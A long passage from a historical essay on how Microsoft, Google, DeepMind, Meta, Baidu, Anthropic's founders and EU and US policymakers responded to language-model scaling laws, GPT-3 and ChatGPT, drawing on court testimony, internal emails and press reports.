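These doubts were reasonable. Altman was asking for a very large discount so that a program could get better at a video game, and he didn't explain in the request how that would lead to a product. The executives also gave little attention to whether OpenAI was right about computing power. They argued mostly about publicity, Azure's sales, and the risk of losing a customer to Amazon, which they could settle without an opinion on scaling.

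### What worried Kevin Scott

By 12 June 2019, Scott had changed his mind. In an email that day to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, he admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's researchers while they competed to build the most impressive game-playing program (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). They had since used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Scott "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models.

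His main example was BERT-Large, Google's 2018 language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own copy because its computing systems were not good enough. Scott reckoned that Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began. By the time Microsoft finished, Google had therefore had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. The effects were already visible in Google Search, where one measure of how well it answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points, and in Gmail, where sentence completion was becoming "scarily good".

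Scott thought that Microsoft had very good machine-learning researchers, but that their core teams were small, their ambitions were limited, and the company was several years behind in the scale of its training. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this".

None of this required a scaling law, because Scott had seen a competitor train a bigger language model and get a better search engine. But he did treat scale as what Microsoft lacked, so in a loose sense he was already persuaded that it mattered.

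The email has limits as evidence. Most of the released copy is redacted, and the readable part is mainly about Google, although the subject line is "Thoughts on OpenAI". Scott may have discussed OpenAI's models, or even its internal results, in the redacted passages. The email came out through a different case, the US government's antitrust suit against Google, so Musk's lawyers did not choose it. Its exhibit number begins with DX, the usual label for a defendant's exhibit. If Google's lawyers submitted it, they had their own reason to show that Microsoft had fallen behind through lack of effort.

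### The first billion

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board that month to approve an investment of $1 billion. Their memo, which became public in Musk's case, supports the readable part of the email. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott wrote that Google had used its own training systems to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. He argued that building a similar programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and the people.

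In the memo, Scott also explained why Microsoft wanted OpenAI in particular as a customer. He argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands were so far beyond everyone else's that Microsoft's engineers would learn from them what to build. Google's own researchers filled this role at Google. OpenAI's demand for GPUs, which had been a reason to turn it down in early 2018, had become a reason to invest by 2019.

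Gates disagreed. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own" and build the technology in-house. Microsoft could train large models itself, and by the time GPT-3 came out it had built Turing-NLG, which was 50 times the size of BERT, a model it had struggled with. But GPT-3 was ten times larger still, and Nadella and Scott had not wanted to wait while Microsoft's teams learned. Nadella also testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. He said this after ChatGPT had proved him right, though Scott's remarks about language models in June 2019 give his account some support.

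Microsoft announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, that the two companies would develop supercomputers together, and that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion dollars. Because it supplied 85% of the capital in OpenAI's new company, it had an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger.

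Hood was unimpressed by the cap on profits, which she noted was larger than 90% of public companies. She thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from its capped share of the profits. An investor with that view had to believe only that OpenAI would keep needing more computers and that Microsoft would learn how to build them, not that AGI was near or even possible.

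### The decision to train GPT-3

Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They must have started work on the machine well before OpenAI published its scaling laws. But OpenAI's staff could learn of the findings before the paper came out, because their own company was doing the research.

A few months after the GPT-3 project ended, Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, described how the research had influenced it. Brown (2020), in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, began with GPT-2, which could attempt tasks such as translation and summarising without being trained for them, but did them terribly. For summarising, OpenAI compared it with, among other methods, picking three sentences from the article at random. Brown was interested in the way the scores rose as the models grew. He called this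 a rough prediction, without much evidence behind it, that larger models would do better.

While Brown and others were starting on GPT-3, a separate group made up largely of physicists was working out the scaling laws. Brown compared their results to what economists call a production function, a formula for how much output a factory gets from given inputs. In his account, OpenAI had three predictions to go on:

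- The loss would keep falling as models grew. The scaling laws projected this in detail.
- Larger models would get more out of the text in front of them. The scaling group had measured how well models predicted each successive token in a passage, and found that predictions improved further into the passage, especially in large models. This is the basis of few-shot learning.
- A lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. This came from GPT-2 and a small number of tests, not from the scaling laws.

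Brown said these predictions and the evidence for them so far were "enough for OpenAI to be willing to invest" in another two orders of magnitude. He also thought the wide range of the fits made the next step look less daring.

Even so, Brown had put the chance that GPT-3 would stay on the scaling curve at only about 60%. The physicists were more confident. Brown recalled this figure after the result was known, but people who misremember their forecasts usually make them look better, and 60% is not an impressive forecast.

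A 60% chance was enough to justify the bet. Gwern estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts the cost of the whole project in the tens of millions, which presumably includes more than the final training run. Either figure is a small part of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in compute, giving the project's leader, Dario Amodei, between 50 and 60% of its total, which other teams could have used.

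OpenAI also chose size over improvements it knew about. Brown told his audience that GPT-3's design was "totally outdated" and that T5, a model Google had released while his team was working, showed how much better it could have been. He said the main innovation was making the model very, very big.

Amodei had been open to this idea for years. He joined Baidu in 2014 and worked on speech recognition, where he saw what he calls "very smooth trends" as models grew. Greg Diamos, who encouraged Baidu to hire him and later co-wrote its 2019 projection for language models, told Big Technology that it was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei says that GPT-2 convinced him to keep scaling. It could already translate from a few examples in the prompt, though very badly. Amodei and his colleagues expected this pattern to continue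 as the models grew, though some people saw only a bad translator.

By that account, Amodei would probably have pushed for a larger model even without the scaling laws, but the laws seem to have changed the size of the step. OpenAI had made GPT-2 about ten times larger than the first GPT, and another tenfold increase would have been a natural next move. With the laws, its researchers could defend a jump of more than a hundredfold to colleagues who controlled the money and the machines. They also had unusually easy access to a receptive leader. Willison (2025) notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Amodei co-wrote the scaling laws paper and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

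### The founders of Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and several others, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. At least four of the founders (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) had co-written the scaling laws paper.

Amodei has since said that he left OpenAI because he believed in scaling and was concerned about safety. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on leaving Sam Altman’s OpenAI to start Anthropic*, from telecomlive.in, quotes him as saying that many people inside OpenAI "didn't believe it at all" when they saw how much models improved with scale. That is hard to believe of OpenAI's leaders by the time he left, since they had given him more than half of the company's computers to test the idea, but it may be true of some colleagues in 2019.

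The dispute that Big Technology describes was mostly about control. Its account draws on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei, his colleagues and his competitors. Amodei directed the training of OpenAI's models but did not decide when to release them, how to deploy them, whom to hire or how the company presented itself. He implies that he did not trust the people who made those decisions. Clark says the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views. Some at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety as a way to take over the company.

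Belief in scaling made this argument more important. Clark recalls that Amodei assumed the technology would work. In Clark's account, anyone who expects a machine as smart as a person has to worry about its safety. A colleague who expected language models to level off could have treated releasing the next one as an ordinary product decision.

Anthropic's founders planned on a scale that made sense only if the trend continued. When the investor Anjney Midha asked Amodei how much the new company needed to get started, Midha at first thought the answer was $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark told Big Technology in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion by then, and founders of successful companies often remember success as inevitable. The request for $500 million is better evidence of what they believed at the time, although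 it also comes from a later recollection.

Anthropic's investors did not necessarily share its founders' belief in scale. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the first to invest. He says that an early investor in such a company has "essentially no data" and has to judge the people, and that he thought Anthropic would be a very interesting research lab. Amodei told investors that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, which could persuade someone who had never looked at a loss curve.

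### Microsoft's later investments

Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, which it did not disclose until 2023. While the companies were negotiating, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

The scaling laws probably influenced this second investment indirectly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly because of them, and GPT-3 gave Microsoft a working product to license. There is little sign that Microsoft's executives used the laws themselves. None of their messages that GeekWire quotes mentions a scaling law, but that is weak evidence, because Musk's lawyers were looking for documents about OpenAI's non-profit mission, not technical ones.

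By 2022 Microsoft was judging OpenAI by its sales. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that revenue before they could justify the next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response.

Nadella was already weighing that investment in April 2022. In an email that GeekWire reported from the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing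 away from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door", meaning that it would be hard to reverse.

Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's success cannot have started the talks, though it came before Microsoft completed the investment in January 2023. OpenAI had more to offer during the talks than the public knew, because GPT-4 finished training in about August, as Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

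That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had committed since 2019. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero. He had an interest in stressing the risk, since Musk's lawyers were using the memo to show how much Microsoft stood to gain. But in January 2018 Microsoft's executives had not thought OpenAI worth a discount on Microsoft's computing.

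## How did the other large laboratories respond?

By the end of 2022, laboratories other than OpenAI had announced at least eleven language models with as many parameters as GPT-3. A laboratory could train such a model without sharing OpenAI's view that scale could lead to general intelligence, and without selling the result. Meta trained one and shared it with researchers, although its chief AI scientist doubted the whole approach. Google had researchers who believed in large language models years before most people had heard of them, but its executives would not let the public use the researchers' chatbot.

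### What Google knew by 2018

Google had more experience with large language models than anyone. Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, worked in 2007 on models with 300 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, according to *Jeffrey Dean*, his page on Google's research site. These models were tables of how often short sequences of words occur, which Google used to improve translation. By the mid-2010s, Google was moving to neural networks and had designed its own chips, called TPUs, for them. Dean had calculated that if everyone with an Android phone used speech recognition for three minutes a day, Google would need twice as many data centres.

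In 2017 eight Google researchers published the Transformer. One of them, Noam Shazeer, soon argued for a model close to the size of GPT-3. *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025) reproduces the slides of a 2018 talk in which he compared two Transformers. Both had been trained on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, and each then had to write that article from the title. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as an "American voodoo activist". The model with 5 billion described him as a lawyer and politician who was president from March 1861 until his assassination in April 1865, but it wrongly called him the 19th president rather than the 16th and gave his birthplace as New Jersey.

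Shazeer then worked out what a larger model would take:

- For 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, one TPU would need a day. Google rented them out at $1.35 an hour.
- For 100 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a machine a thousand times faster would need a week.

His next slide read "So build a supercomputer". A thousand TPUs for a week would cost about $227,000 at that price. The real cost would have been higher, because chips lose time passing data to one another, but still trivial for Google. The training run he described would have used about a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

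Shazeer followed these slides with one that read "I Told You So", and when choosing old slides to show in 2025 he had reason to pick ones that looked good. But he and his colleagues had published a method for training 5-billion-parameter Transformers in 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so the central claim does not depend on his memory. The talk had no fitted curve, so it was not a projection like OpenAI's laws. But Shazeer's assumption that text should grow in proportion to parameters was more accurate than those laws, as DeepMind later found. He allowed only one token per parameter, though, while DeepMind's rule is about 20.

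Others at Google saw a threat to the company. Willison (2024) quotes an internal message that the search engineer Eric Lehman wrote after Google built BERT, the language model that later worried Microsoft's Kevin Scott. Google's search engine had an advantage over its rivals because Google could learn from billions of people's clicks which results were useful. Lehman thought BERT had shown that a model could largely replace that feedback by learning from raw text, so Microsoft, Baidu or "even a startup" might build a better search engine. He noted that a small start-up had already beaten Google's new translation system on benchmarks.

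Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), that the company had "messed up" after publishing the Transformer paper. He said it had not taken the Transformer seriously enough to invest in scaling up the computing, and that it was "too scared" to show chatbots to people because chatbots say dumb things.

The first failure began before OpenAI had published any scaling laws, so Google could not have been ignoring them then. Brin also doesn't think scale was the main thing Google missed. He told the same audience that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing over the past decade.

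### Meena

Google announced its chatbot Meena on 28 January 2020, the same month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started it as a side project. Meena had 1.7 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2023) write that Meena was briefly the best large language model in the world, until GPT-3 overtook it with more than 65 times the parameters, 60 times the tokens and 4,000 times the compute. The parameter figure is right, but the token and compute figures cannot be. GPT-3 trained on roughly 214 billion words, about five times as many as Meena's collection contained, and Google's researchers trained Meena on that collection many times over. They ran the training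 for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, training used about 1,260 petaflop/s-days, or a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Google had already used a comparable amount of computing to train a chatbot, Meena, before GPT-3 came out. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, while DeepMind's later rule would have given about 30 billion for that much computing and OpenAI's recipe far more. Brin's complaint about computing may be true of Google as a whole, but the Meena team's main mistake was training too small a model with the computing it had. A published scaling law, even one with OpenAI's errors in it, could have helped the team choose a larger one.

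Shazeer responded to Meena with an internal memo called "MEENA Eats The World". Patel and Nishball report that he expected language models to become part of people's lives in many ways and to take up most of the world's computing. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that Shazeer thought Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars.

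Google has not published the memo, so these accounts come from people who had read or heard about it, and they spoke after ChatGPT had made it look prophetic. Patel and Nishball say decision makers mostly ignored or even laughed at it. An executive in early 2020 could reasonably have doubted that a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, which often made things up, would replace the most profitable product on the internet. Shazeer's case depended on what a much larger model would do, and GPT-3 did not exist yet.

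### Why Google kept it private

The fullest account of the dispute is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Over the years, De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, add it to Google Assistant, and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused.

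Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the executives had decided it did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. The company had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to identify drone targets. Staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler.

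The team kept working and renamed the chatbot LaMDA after giving it more data and computing power. The argument over the chatbot grew more heated in late 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google who had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it by email. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

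Executives also had commercial worries, because Google, unlike OpenAI, had a search engine to protect. Search advertising supplied most of Alphabet's revenue, which was nearly $283 billion in 2022, and current and former employees told the newspaper that a chatbot's mistakes might damage that business. A chatbot that summarised websites could also take readers away from publishers, with whom Google already had long-running disputes.

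Executives could have had all of these worries and still expected language models to keep improving. If anything, a more convincing chatbot would have made some of the worries worse. Pichai evidently valued the project, because he personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay and continue it, but he would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

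Fox Business relies mostly on people who had wanted Google to move faster, but Google did not dispute the main facts in its reply. A spokesman said that reviewers had barred the chatbot from wider release for various reasons, and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. There was some evidence for the second point, since people who had used tools built on LaMDA said it sometimes made up restaurants when asked for recommendations.

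Google nearly released a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, says Google dropped the plan when his views began causing controversy inside the company. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA. In August 2022, it let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations, one of which limited the conversation to dogs.

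Google could also train large models. It announced PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in April 2022, but did not offer outside developers access until March 2023. It used smaller language models widely, but in places where users hardly noticed them, such as interpreting search queries. Google was also modest about what the models had achieved, writing in *Understanding the world through language* that "our systems still don't understand language the way people do".

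### After ChatGPT

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google CEO Sundar Pichai issued a "code red" telling staff to focus on generative AI products, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. One team received an internal memo with instructions to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2023).

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. On 21 March Google opened a public waiting list. In *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, Liedtke (2023) describes this as a scramble to catch up with Microsoft. Google had kept the technology from the public for more than three years after announcing Meena, but opened it less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

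LaMDA had improved over those years, but hardly enough in the last few months to explain the change. Google now accepted mistakes that it had previously treated as a reason to wait. It said that it often reconsiders when a product is ready, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. Google's and Microsoft's February previews both contained factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with Bing after the chatbot gave users disturbing replies.

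Google also reorganised its research, which was split between Google Brain and DeepMind, a company it had bought in 2014 that worked largely on its own. Dean told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that he had written a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". In April 2023 Pichai combined the two groups under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and said that one team backed by Google's computing would make faster progress (Fortune, 2023). Two groups that each train their own large model need twice the computing, so a company that expects larger models to perform better has a strong reason to merge them. Google did so three years after the GPT-3 paper and less than five months after the release of ChatGPT.

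In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and De Freitas. Shazeer helped lead development of its Gemini models, and by November 2025 Fortune (2025) judged that Google was no longer behind. That recovery suggests that Google had not been short of researchers or machines. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Shazeer left again in June 2026 for OpenAI.

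### DeepMind

In 2020 some readers of Gwern's essay wondered whether DeepMind had secretly trained a giant language model. Gwern thought it had not, because DeepMind did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. In Gwern's account, Hassabis expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain's abilities one at a time. Researchers would have to invent each part first, and then might have to make it very large. This is the weak version of the scaling hypothesis. DeepMind could work slowly because it had Google's money and a large staff. OpenAI had neither, so if it was wrong about scale, it would have lost to DeepMind anyway.

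DeepMind's actions soon contradicted part of this. It trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, and announced it a year later. Anyone judging by announcements would have thought DeepMind took 18 months to respond. By 2022, after Chinchilla, Gwern agreed that DeepMind had moved far and quickly towards scaling.

It is harder to establish what DeepMind believed. Its researchers reported that size had helped Gopher most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics, which would not have persuaded anyone that size was enough. While Gopher was training, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately. AlphaFold 2 owed much of its success to a design made for that one problem, so DeepMind had fresh evidence that inventing new methods worked.

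Gato, from May 2022, was closer to the strong version of the hypothesis. It was a single Transformer that could play video games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, treating all of them as sequences of tokens. But it had only about 1.2 billion parameters, partly because it had to run fast enough to control the robot. Gwern, who had hoped for a much larger successor, says the merger ended that line of research because Pichai wanted DeepMind to build a rival to ChatGPT.

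Hassabis has since said that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas, and that general intelligence will probably need both. So Gwern seems to have been broadly right about Hassabis's beliefs. But he was wrong to infer from them that DeepMind would not train a very large language model, since a laboratory that considers scale as important as new ideas has plenty of reason to train one.

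DeepMind was no quicker than the rest of Google to release anything. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla that was trained using people's ratings and could look up evidence on the web. Sparrow was much like the chatbot OpenAI was about to launch, but DeepMind kept it as a research project.

### Meta

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3 in size and roughly in performance. It published the engineers' logbook and gave the model to researchers who applied for it. Training took about two months, and hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. The logbook gave other groups some of the practical detail missing from the GPT-3 paper.

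Meta wanted more people to be able to study large models, including their faults. That did not require believing that the models would lead to general intelligence, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, plainly did not believe it. In 2022 Gwern found the laboratory puzzling because LeCun scoffed at scaling even though it kept buying hardware and its most interesting work depended on scale. Gwern suspected that LeCun's attitude discouraged researchers there from proposing ambitious scaling projects.

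Meta was more willing than Google to release its models to the public. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot based on OPT-175B, to Americans on a public website. Few people remember it, although it had as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out almost four months before ChatGPT. On 15 November Meta released Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific writing, but took down the public demonstration after three days because it produced confident nonsense in the style of research papers. ChatGPT made similar mistakes when it came out two weeks later.

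Releasing Meena in 2020 would probably not have been enough to give Google ChatGPT's success, since BlenderBot 3 was also a large model on a public web page and did not achieve it. OpenAI had spent much longer learning from paying customers and training its models to follow instructions, and users noticed the difference. Google's executives were also right to expect bad publicity, as Meta got plenty within three days of releasing Galactica.

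### Baidu and the other Chinese laboratories

Baidu published the first broad set of scaling curves in 2017 but did not announce a model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021, when it presented ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters.

In 2019, Baidu's researchers sketched a training run that would take a week on 2,048 chips. At the usual rental price at the time, around $3 an hour per chip, the run would have cost about $1 million. Baidu could easily have paid that, so cost is not a good explanation for its delay.

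A better explanation is that the people at Baidu who understood the curves left, or did not run the company's products. The scaling work came from Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's AI research, left in March 2017, before the first paper appeared. Dario Amodei went on to lead GPT-3 at OpenAI. Sharan Narang, a co-author of the 2017 study, moved to Google and became one of the leaders of PaLM. The curves may also have seemed discouraging. Language had the shallowest ones, so a manager choosing where to spend money could reasonably have picked images or speech.

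Other Chinese laboratories responded quickly to GPT-3. In April 2021, Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, which they trained on Huawei's own chips. In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That number is misleading because Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token and so needs far less computing than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Gwern found the samples from PanGu and Wu Dao generally underwhelming, but also thought that language barriers and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge Chinese work.

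These laboratories built larger models much sooner than they released products. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, five days before Google opened the waiting list for Bard. Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of August.

### How many followed GPT-3?

In 2020 Gwern had doubted that GPT-3 would change many research philosophies or start an arms race. These are the main models of at least its size that other organisations announced by the end of 2022:

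| Announced | Organisation | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huawei and partners | PanGu-α | 200 billion |
| May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion |
| June 2021 | Beijing Academy of AI | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion (mixture of experts) |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion |
| September 2021 | Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion |
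| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion |
| July 2022 | BigScience (international volunteers) | BLOOM | 176 billion |

Gwern's forecast of how many organisations would train such models was wrong. Eight of the eleven models appeared within 19 months of the GPT-3 paper. Smaller companies could train them as well as large ones, and BigScience used a French public supercomputer.

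Gwern was closer to right about research philosophies. Several of these projects stopped close to GPT-3's size, as one would expect from organisations copying a known success. OpenAI had relied on a scaling-law projection when it trained GPT-3, but most of its followers did not have to, because they had already seen a model with 175 billion parameters work. DeepMind is the main exception, since it designed Chinchilla from its own scaling curves.

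The large laboratories competed little before ChatGPT, at least in selling chatbots. AI21 sold access to Jurassic-1, and Meta and BigScience shared their models, but DeepMind and Google kept Gopher and PaLM private.

### "The most important wrong prediction"

In a May 2022 essay, Gwern predicted that over the next two years the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their best models directly. Gwern expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. Gwern later called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay, because fear of ChatGPT led these companies to release their own chatbots.

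That description fit Google well for six months, and start-ups did produce the striking applications, most notably ChatGPT. Gwern compares ChatGPT's launch to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and argues that nobody, even inside OpenAI, could have predicted such a moment.

The date and size of the reaction were hard to foresee. But Gwern had expected start-ups to release impressive products and still assumed that the large companies would stay out. A company that holds back a product to protect its main business has much less reason to do so once a competitor threatens that business with the same product. Lehman had warned Google about such a competitor soon after BERT, well before GPT-3.

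## Were governments, schools and safety funders prepared?

Governments and schools had hardly planned for a product like ChatGPT. The charities that fund AI safety research had been preparing for powerful AI since 2015, but the largest of them later admitted that it had hired and spent too slowly. None of these bodies trained large models. They did not need to trust scaling laws to start planning, because GPT-3 had already existed for two and a half years when ChatGPT came out.

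### A law built around intended uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the use their maker intended. It would ban a few uses. Companies selling systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing students, would have to test and document those systems and let people oversee them. Most other uses would carry few or no duties, though chatbot makers would have to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine, and anyone who published a deepfake would have to label it.

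GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, because OpenAI had not built it for any one purpose. Nobody could list its uses in advance either, as Ganguli and colleagues warned policymakers in early 2022. The draft had no rules for such a model. The closest it came was a recital asking suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The rules arrived in steps:

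| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | No rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian compromise | Exempt, unless someone puts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French compromise | Some duties, if it could serve a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Member states' position | The same idea, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for "foundation models", whatever their use |
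| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all such models, and more for the most powerful |

Slovenia chaired the talks among member states on the AI Act in late 2021 and proposed exempting general-purpose AI. The proposal's recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), defines general-purpose AI by functions such as "audio/video generation, pattern detection, question answering, translation", and treats such systems as having no intended purpose in the legal sense. Slovenia drew on discussions and on written comments from 18 member states, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2021). So 18 months after GPT-3, the negotiators had noticed general-purpose AI and chosen to leave it out. Academics at the Brussels Privacy Hub pointed out the exclusion in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*.

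There was a case for placing the duties on the company using a model. A start-up that sorts job applications with a language model knows how it is using the model, while the developer may not. But the start-up usually can't inspect or retrain the model, so it would have duties that only the developer could meet.

France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) quotes its reason as "a fair sharing of responsibilities" among the companies involved. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the new definition also covered open-source software. The French argument was about dividing legal duties between firms, although PaLM and DALL-E 2 had come out the month before the proposal. It would have applied even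 if general-purpose systems, such as speech-recognition programs, never improved.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine published the paper the following year.

General-purpose AI was in the draft law before ChatGPT's release. Member states adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, but their ambassadors had already approved the text in November. ChatGPT changed how much the law would require of developers. Parliament's version, from June 2023, put duties on the developer of a foundation model even if nobody used the model for anything high-risk. The Council of the EU (2023) describes both versions as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

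In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. They failed, but developers of open models got relief. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the talks, exempted models with public parameters from most duties.

The EU's final law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 took and four times as many as PaLM took. Legislators who chose this threshold were assuming that compute is a fair guide to capability, so the EU wrote something like the scaling hypothesis into law. This happened more than three years after the GPT-3 paper, when ChatGPT had already been out for a year.

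The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In April 2026 member states were still negotiating over who should supervise an AI system when one company makes both it and its underlying model, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The EU may still have benefited from moving slowly. If it had passed the Commission's draft quickly, the law would have had no rules for the models behind the most widely used AI product.

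### What Washington was preparing for

The US government took AI seriously well before ChatGPT, but mostly as a matter of defence and competition with China. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has chapters on warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence work and technical talent in government. When the final version came out that March, the Computing Research Association highlighted its calls for large new investments in AI research and the workforce, and its guidance on using AI in war, in *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021).

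The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence covers the state of the field in a chapter called *AI in Context*. The chapter credits the previous decade's progress to large-scale machine learning, which let engineers build models "that can be trained to specific problem domains". That described most AI in 2021 well, but not GPT-3, which was new because it could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

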